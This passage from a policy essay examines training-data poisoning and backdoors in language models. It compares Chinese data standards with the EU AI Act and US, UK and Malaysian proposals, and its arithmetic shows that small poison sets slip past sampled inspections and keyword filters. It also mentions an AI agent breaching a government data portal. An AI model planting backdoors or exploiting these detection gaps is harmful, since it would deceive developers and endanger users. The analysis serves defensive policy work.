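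The ministry's general point that Chinese training data are poor has better support. Zhang says that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the data in the world's large training sets, which pushes Chinese developers towards machine translations and text generated by other models. In September 2025, researchers found that spam from the Chinese-language web had polluted language models. According to one headline reproduced in OECD's *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds* (2025), the name of a pornographic actress appeared in GPT-4o's training data 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese greeting. GPT-4o is American, so the problem also affects companies outside China.

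### What the Chinese standards require

Two national standards on training data had already come out in April 2025 and took effect that November. One sets basic safety requirements for public generative AI services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The other, GB/T 45652, deals specifically with data for pretraining and later training. The prefix GB/T marks a recommended standard, so neither is binding in the way a statute is. But the basic standard supports the official filing and registration of services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has good reason to follow it.

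Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must repeat the check on the data it collects, applying the same limit. It must then filter all the remaining data using keywords, software classifiers or human spot checks. The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 entries, and developers must update it at least weekly.

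In a final assessment, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must be acceptable.

A "source" can be a single web domain or a whole public dataset, and the choice can change the result of the 5% test. A propaganda site assessed on its own would fail, but a dataset drawn from millions of domains, including that site, would pass because the site would hardly affect the average.

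The standards also contain data integrity measures more specific than anything in the AI Act. Under GB/T 45652, developers are to record the web address of every page they use, keep training batches separate and labelled so that they can trace the contents, back up stored data and encrypt data in transit. If investigators later found that one domain was hostile, a developer with such records could remove that domain's pages before the next training run.

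The rules on poisoning are weaker than those on forbidden content. GB/T 45652 describes two kinds of poisoning attack, one that makes a model worse in general and one that makes it give wrong outputs for particular inputs. It recommends that developers look for poisoned data, but the assessment treats this check as optional, while the limits on forbidden content must be met to pass. The basic standard does require developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, and suggests further training to remove any they find. On current evidence, such inspections would miss many backdoors.

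### What a check of 4,000 documents can find

Suppose that an attacker has hidden 250 poisoned documents, the number that planted a backdoor in the 2025 experiment, among 100 million clean ones. The chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains none of them is

(1 − 250/100,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.99

so the sample has about a 1% chance of containing even one. The inspector would also have to recognize it, which is unlikely if it looks like a routine change log. And a single bad document would not matter for the result, because a 96% pass mark allows 160 of them.

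Inspectors would need to read about 277,000 documents to have an even chance of drawing at least one poisoned document. At a minute each, this would take one person working full time more than two years. The software check covers 10% of the data, which would contain about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents. But its keyword lists and classifiers look for known kinds of forbidden content, which a poisoned document need not contain.

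Sampling is good at measuring common problems. If 5% of a dataset is spam or forbidden content, a sample of 4,000 will contain about 200 such items, and the count will fall within the limit of 160 only about once in 500 tries. These odds are about the same for a dataset of a million documents as for one of ten billion. A sample of this size would therefore expose a careless supplier, a broken filter or a site of mostly propaganda.

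Developers could also detect poisoned documents by sampling within a single subject. If the 250 poisoned documents all concern one drug, and the dataset contains 2,000 documents about that drug, a random check of 40 of the 2,000 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one poisoned document. A doctor reading those 40 might notice the false claims. Nobody can do this for every subject, but a developer could do it for the few hundred where an error would be most dangerous. This method would not find a backdoor whose trigger and subject are unknown.

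### Tampering and forbidden content

The Chinese standard groups "illegal and unhealthy" content into 29 kinds of risk. The first group covers violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information". The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and violations of individual rights such as privacy. Content that contradicts scientific knowledge falls into a separate category and does not count towards the 5% limit, so a site full of harmless but false claims about physics could pass.

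Screening training data against a list of content is very different from checking its integrity. A genuine, unaltered newspaper article that criticizes the Communist Party could count against the site that published it. A forged technical note that teaches a coding agent to run an attacker's command may contain nothing on the list that a filter would recognize.

Chinese officials and experts often treat ideological conformity and protection against tampering as one problem. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published for comment draft rules for AI companions and other human-like services. The same list in the draft asks developers to use data that conform to core socialist values and to prevent data poisoning and tampering, according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Zhang described poisoning as injecting content contrary to those values, and gave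 the example of foreign models that had produced "separatist" statements about Tibet. He gave no evidence that anyone had planted the statements, and a model could easily have learned them from ordinary foreign reporting.

The Chinese government justifies the combination by pointing to the influence of these services. A chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people could spread a rumour faster than any newspaper, and the government sees little difference between a rumour that an attacker planted and one that a crawler picked up by accident. This is partly reasonable, because accidental falsehoods can do as much harm as deliberate ones. Developers elsewhere also remove a lot of text that has nothing to do with tampering, including pornography and spam.

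The main objection is that the state decides what counts as contamination and can apply the word to true statements it dislikes. CSET says that an earlier draft of the training data standard defined safety to include censoring criticism of Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. A model trained on data filtered this way will contain less information about those subjects, and its users won't be able to tell what is missing. The rules may also worsen bias in Beijing's favor. Developers who use foreign data must mix in a "reasonable" proportion of data from mainland China, where state media are prominent and critics have few places to publish. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that even American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Chinese models would probably have a stronger slant, because their developers must also filter out criticism.

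The EU gives a different reason for its rules. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, part of the Act's introductory text, says that good data help a high-risk system to work "as intended and safely" and keep it from discriminating illegally. The law treats an AI system much like a lift or a medical device, whose maker has to show that it won't hurt its users. Article 10 doesn't prohibit developers from including text that offends a government in their training data.

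That approach protects free expression better, but it handles shared risks poorly. If a hundred companies build recruitment or banking tools on the same poisoned model, each documents only its own product, and none may be able to see the common fault. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and could look for such faults, but it has no rule on the accuracy of pretraining data to enforce. Companies, by contrast, complain that the rules cost too much. The EU partly conceded this in the July amendment, which says compliance turned out to be more burdensome than expected.

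### Enforcement so far

No company can have broken Article 10 or 15 yet. The AI Office has had its full powers over general-purpose models for only four months, which is little time to investigate a training set of several trillion tokens.

China has taken much more action, mostly against published content and the people who post it. In March 2026, state television's annual consumer rights programme showed how marketing companies flood the web with promotional articles so that chatbots will recommend their clients. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, from the industry outlet 数据猿, describes the programme's undercover test. The China Advertising Association and the social media platform Xiaohongshu announced measures against this manipulation, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026). The Ministry of State Security then said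 hostile foreign forces were using the same technique to spread rumours.

Chinese officials and media call this trade "AI poisoning", but much of it targets the web pages that a chatbot retrieves when it answers, so a standard for training data does not stop it. The businesses that pay for the articles are ordinary advertisers, and treating them as a national security problem makes it harder to tell how much foreign interference there is.

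A later campaign removed or penalized 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026). Its targets included misinformation, impersonation and material harmful to children. Removing false posts may keep some of them out of future training data, but these totals don't measure whether any model has become more accurate.

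CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of its basic standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Several of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard, so they presumably considered most of it achievable. Nobody seems to have published how many data sources developers have rejected, or whether an inspection has ever found a backdoor. The spam study appeared two months before the standards took effect, so repeating it on Chinese models trained since they took effect would at least show whether the compulsory filters remove the kind of contamination that is easiest to find.

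## The arguments over treating data integrity as national security

A government that treats data integrity as national security can use intelligence agencies, defence money and secrecy laws to protect it. It can instead leave data integrity to the companies that train and use AI, under the same laws and security standards as other products. Emilio Iasiello, a cyber intelligence analyst, goes furthest in supporting the national security approach. In OODA Loop's *Information Integrity Is a National Security Must*, he argues that the United States should recognize the integrity of information as a "strategic national asset". Most advocates ask for less, and some of their claims are much better supported than others.

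### Motive and shared sources

Evidence that hostile states have a motive to poison data is easy to find. Somebody has funded the Pravda network for years, and a US Army lawyer has proposed poisoning Chinese and Russian military AI, so officers in Beijing and Moscow have presumably considered doing the same to the United States. Iasiello adds that poisoning is cheap, hard to trace and usable in peacetime. But motive alone proves little, and a state that poisons the public web may contaminate its own models too.

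Activists and advertisers also try to poison AI. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make chatbots useless, and Chinese marketing firms flood the web with material promoting their clients. If these groups cause most of the contamination, an intelligence agency is an odd choice to deal with it.

The claim that everyone depends on public sources that few people guard has better support. Sackley, in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, compares datasets to water pipes that developers have ignored while polishing the taps. Common Crawl, a small nonprofit, copies web pages without checking whether they are true, and volunteers look after Wikipedia. Hershkovitz calls it "self-poisoning" when organizations download a poisoned public dataset and build it into their own products. So many publishers,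 developers and customers share responsibility for the data that each can reasonably expect someone else to check it.

Public sources have one advantage over private ones because outsiders can inspect them. Volunteers catch many malicious edits to Wikipedia, and outside researchers found the expired domains in the image datasets. Nobody outside a company can inspect its private post-training data.

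### Costs that fall on other people

In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, Banerjee and Aarne compare integrity with availability. When an AI service goes down, the developer loses revenue immediately, so companies work hard to prevent outages without government pressure. A backdoor may go unnoticed for years. Banerjee and Aarne accept that it would also hurt the developer's reputation, but most of the damage would fall on customers and the people they serve.

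Some made-up figures show why this matters. Suppose a compromised model would cost its developer $2 billion in lost sales and lawsuits, and everyone else $50 billion. A safeguard that halves the risk costs $100 million a year. If *p* is the yearly chance of a compromise without the safeguard, the safeguard is worth buying when

for the developer: 0.5 × *p* × $2 billion > $100 million, so *p* > 10%

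for society as a whole: 0.5 × *p* × $52 billion > $100 million, so *p* > about 0.4%

If the real chance is 2%, a sensible developer won't buy a safeguard that society needs. Developers would have more reason to buy it if customers could recover their losses in court, or if customers could tell which models were well protected and paid more for them.

Companies have studied the problem. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues showed how poisoned datasets and saved copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. They work for Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in studying such attacks because it sells both coding agents and security software. However, it is easier for a company to publish research than to slow down a release.

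### Intelligence and recovery

Advocates also argue that only governments know what hostile intelligence services are planning. This is partly true. A French agency exposed the Pravda network, and the FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft within five days. But developers hold the training data, the access logs and the models, and a government can't check data for poisoning if it has never received it. Because each has information the other lacks, the case for sharing information is stronger than the case for putting the government in charge.

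A calculation by Banerjee and Aarne shows why a tip could be valuable. They assume a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data, in which about 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough for a simple backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to supply 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the data. A list of the websites that a hostile service controls might therefore help more than a slightly better filter. The starting figure comes from the 250-document experiment, so the calculation applies to a backdoor that produces gibberish, and a harmful one would probably take far more poison.

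The time and expense of recovery depend on which data are contaminated. Hershkovitz considers current methods of making a model unlearn data unreliable, and without a reliable method a developer has to retrain the model, which is expensive. Restoring a copy saved before the poisoning would be cheaper, but poison scattered through the data may have been there from the start, in which case no clean copy exists. Contaminated operational data are usually much easier to correct, as the quick recovery from the false White House tweet showed. The recovery argument therefore supports special protection for the few models that much of the economy shares, but does little to justify government supervision of news or search.

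### Few confirmed attacks and easier methods

The sceptics' best evidence is the lack of confirmed attacks. Hershkovitz had every reason to find dramatic ones, but his four leading cases are weak evidence. Two are researchers' demonstrations: the work on Wikipedia and expired domains, and a 2018 study that showed on paper how altered records could distort doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The third is the Pravda network, whose effect on what models learn is unknown. The fourth is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations in 2016 until users taught it to post abuse, which embarrassed Microsoft but threatened no country.

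Advocates reply that a good backdoor stays hidden, so nobody should expect to have found one. If, as a rough assumption, each backdoor had a 20% chance of being discovered by now, there would be about a 33% chance that five had all stayed secret (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), but only about a 1% chance that twenty had. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread poisoning but poor evidence against a handful of careful operations. If the chance of discovery is much lower than 20%, it is poor evidence against widespread poisoning too.

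Attackers also have easier methods than poisoning training data, as the Binance theft showed. Money spent on detecting poisoned data cannot be spent on protecting passwords, which attackers are already stealing.

Sceptics can also cite Sherman, who found that ordinary security already covers much of the risk. But he makes exceptions for poisoned training data and backdoors, so his finding does not address the advocates' main worry.

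Although Hershkovitz is an advocate, he offers a historical reason for caution. In the 1990s, American strategists promised that new technology would bring "information dominance" in war, while engineers doubted that it could. In discussions of AI today, he sees the same gap between what strategists say and what the technology can do.

### What a security label permits

Labeling a problem a national security matter usually leads to secrecy about it. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to classify the results of its tests on AI companies, so that attackers can't use them as a guide, and to share only anonymized lessons. Secrecy is reasonable while a flaw remains unrepaired, but much of the progress on data poisoning has come from publishing research openly. Carlini's team told the publishers of image datasets about the expired domains, and several added checksums. If an agency had discovered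 the same problem in a classified exercise, the volunteers and academics who maintain such datasets might never have heard of it.

Treating data integrity as national security can also justify censorship. China's rules already treat criticism of the Communist Party and tampering with data as parts of one problem. Democratic governments face a milder temptation to censor. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to test the models it buys for ideological bias, but they admit that such tests easily become political because people disagree about what is neutral.

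Trade barriers can arise without anyone intending them. In Sherman's example, two legislatures write rules for "AI data", but one means only training data and the other means every kind of data a system uses. A small company selling in both countries would have to satisfy two incompatible sets of rules. Governments may also use the national security label deliberately. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords complained that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act. The order shows how suddenly a government can intervene once it calls something a security matter, although it did not concern data integrity.

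Finally, governments can corrupt data themselves. Armed forces cause most of the serious deliberate interference with aircraft navigation. From 2007, Argentina's government published inflation figures well below the real rate, and the International Monetary Fund censured it in 2013. A model trained on those figures would have learned false inflation rates, even though every signature and checksum would have been valid. A government can also stop publishing statistics that embarrass it, leaving a gap that no rule on data quality would fill. These are reasons not to make governments the judge of which data are true, though they can still have a role in data security.

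### Testing AI companies

Banerjee and Aarne first propose that the US government pay for red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' networks, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year. By the third year, the tests could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. Developers would pay for repairs and staff time.

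Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 Defense Department exercise. An NSA team used only public tools and ordinary equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, and found the defences inadequate. The exercise helped bring about US Cyber Command, which did not start work until 2010. More recently, and with quicker results, two British government pilots used advanced AI to find and help fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to Woollacott (2026) in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

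Such tests would help against break-ins and employees who tamper with private data. They would help less against poisoned data on the public web, which attackers can plant without a break-in. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test this kind of attack, because poison planted in pretraining has to survive every later stage of training before anyone can measure its effect. Repeating all the training for a test would be very expensive, and testing on a real product might ruin the product.

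### Standards and shared warnings

Their second proposal is a voluntary NIST standard with three levels of protection. The lowest is meant to stop attackers with about ten skilled people and up to $1 million, the middle those with about 100 people and $10 million, and the highest those with 1,000 people working for several years and close to $1 billion. Developers would keep records of where their data came from, require several people to approve changes, and check that the model in use is the one they tested. Taxpayers would pay for writing the standard, and developers would pay for following it. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the measures would slow researchers down.

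This would make it harder to alter stored data or swap one model for another. But a scale based on an attacker's budget doesn't suit web poisoning, since posting false comments costs far less than $1 million. Companies may also be unable to meet a standard, as US defence contractors' trouble with ordinary security requirements shows. A standard would probably work best if government buyers refused models that did not meet it.

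The third proposal is a centre where AI developers, data centre operators and security agencies exchange warnings. If one developer finds a group of websites planting poisoned data, others have probably collected the same pages, so a warning could protect all of them before their next training run. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up the centre and protect members from competition law, because rivals who exchange details of attacks might otherwise be accused of collusion. The government would presumably pay for most of it, with companies contributing staff and information.

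They mention similar arrangements in banking and defence as models but give no results for either. US election officials had a centre of this kind from 2018, but the federal government stopped funding it in 2025, which shows the risk of relying on government money. British experience is more encouraging. A government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits the AI Security Institute with finding many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before releasing their models. This is evidence that companies will act on a government's warnings, but the answer does not mention poisoned data, so it does not show that anyone can supply useful warnings about poisoning.

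### Research programmes

Banerjee and Aarne's last proposal is for US research agencies to hire three programme managers, one each for detecting compromised models, securing the computers that train them, and getting safe work out of models that nobody fully trusts. The government would fund this work. It is aimed at the widest gap in current defences, which is that inspectors can't reliably recognize well-made poisoned data or find a hidden trigger. An earlier US intelligence research programme, TrojAI, worked on detecting backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne call it a success but don't give its results.

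Britain has a clearer example. In an answer to UK Parliament (2026), the government cites its AI Security Institute's large study of backdoor data poisoning. The 250-document experiment, which the institute helped to run, changed what researchers believed about poisoning. But it did not produce a defence, and no research programme is guaranteed to. Research is still the easiest of the four proposals to justify, because it costs little, censors nothing, and would be useful even if the threat turned out to be small.

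### Public datasets and plans for failure

Hershkovitz argues that any national government should count public datasets, model repositories, cloud platforms and its own AI systems as part of the national attack surface, meaning everything an enemy could attack. According to the INSS summary of his memorandum, he also recommends that agencies require provenance and integrity checks when someone creates a dataset or model, rather than waiting until an agency starts to use it.

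Treating data integrity as national security could help protect sources that everyone uses and nobody pays to protect. For example, a government could fund delayed Wikipedia snapshots, signed copies of major datasets or a team that watches for expired domains. Hershkovitz does not say who should pay. Asking volunteers to meet security requirements at their own expense would probably drive some of them away, so the money would have to come from governments or from the developers who use the data. The US set a fair precedent in January 2017 when it designated election systems as critical infrastructure, which gave local officials access to federal help without giving the federal government control of elections. Wikipedia would need the same independence if it accepted similar help, or readers in other countries would have good reason to distrust it.

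Hershkovitz also tells agencies to assume that some poisoning will succeed. An agency should know where its data came from, how far to trust it, and how to keep working when it can no longer be trusted. The agency might keep an older model ready, have staff practise without AI, and decide in advance who can switch a system off. These measures would take extra staff time and slow the agency's work. Companies have long made similar plans for ordinary cyberattacks, and the Binance theft showed the harm in not having one.

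Planning of this kind limits the harm from every loophole, including ones nobody has found, though it does not keep poisoned data out. It also partly answers what Hershkovitz calls a deterrence deficit, because it makes attacks less rewarding even when a government hasn't noticed them and so can't threaten to punish them.

### Positions in Britain and Malaysia

Britain has partly adopted a security framing. DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026) presents control over AI as a matter of national security. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that AI sovereignty "is not about isolationism", as quoted in Government Technology's *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national security*. The £1.6 billion that a minister described to the House of Lords in June goes to British AI companies and hardware, and none of it is specifically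 for protecting data.

The most relevant British measure is EN 304 223, a technical standard that the government worked on with a European standards body. It sets security requirements for AI developers, organizations that use AI, and "data custodians", so the people who hold datasets share the responsibility. So far the government only advises small businesses to consider the standard, and it is still developing a way to test compliance. Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* describes a similar division of labour for computer security in general, with £90 million of new public funding and a voluntary pledge for companies.

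In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a major cyberattack on the country "likely, if not inevitable", and promised to legislate where necessary. He compared it to the breach of an Australian healthcare system, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government data portal. That breach involved no poisoned data, so his warning is a stronger argument for better cyber defence in general than for special rules on training data.

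Malaysian ministers talk mainly about controlling data and keeping it safe. Bernama's *AI Nation* (2026) reports that the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that data sovereignty was crucial to the country's AI plans. He said it meant, among other things, that Malaysia would make its own decisions about using AI. Bernama's *Malaysia Must Act Faster To Boost Technology Capabilities, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister called days later for faster development of local technology to safeguard data. A country can keep all its data at home and still depend on a foreign model whose training data it has never examined. Buying models from several developers in different countries would protect Malaysia against poisoning better than rules on where to store data.

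In November, The Star's *No significant cyber threats to public data, national infrastructure detected, says Fahmi* (2026) reported another minister's assurance that Malaysia had so far detected no significant threat to personal data or digital infrastructure. This is reassuring about break-ins, which leave traces investigators can look for, but it means very little for poisoned models, because no government can reliably detect them.

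### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a serious attack is. With the hypothetical costs above, the $100 million safeguard is worth buying if the yearly chance is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer. Developers could narrow the disagreement by searching their training data for known hostile sources and publishing what they find, which would cost far less than most of the proposed safeguards.

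Sceptics and advocates also disagree about whether markets will respond in time. Sceptics can point to Microsoft's research and to customers who could demand proof of where data came from. Advocates can point to shipping, where insurers have hardly reacted to false position signals. If buyers and insurers react that slowly to a visible danger, they will probably react even more slowly to a hidden one. That is a good reason for governments to use their own purchasing power now, which they can do without regulating anyone else.

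The hardest disagreement is over whether to trust a government to judge data. This is easier to resolve if the government checks only whether someone altered a dataset without permission, who controls a source, and whether a developer kept proper records, because an official can answer these questions without deciding what is true. A useful test for any proposed rule is whether a true article that embarrasses the government could count as contaminated. China's content rules would allow that, but a rule about signatures and records would not. The drawback of the narrower rule is that it would also pass a false article on its author's own website, which someone other than the government would have to catch.
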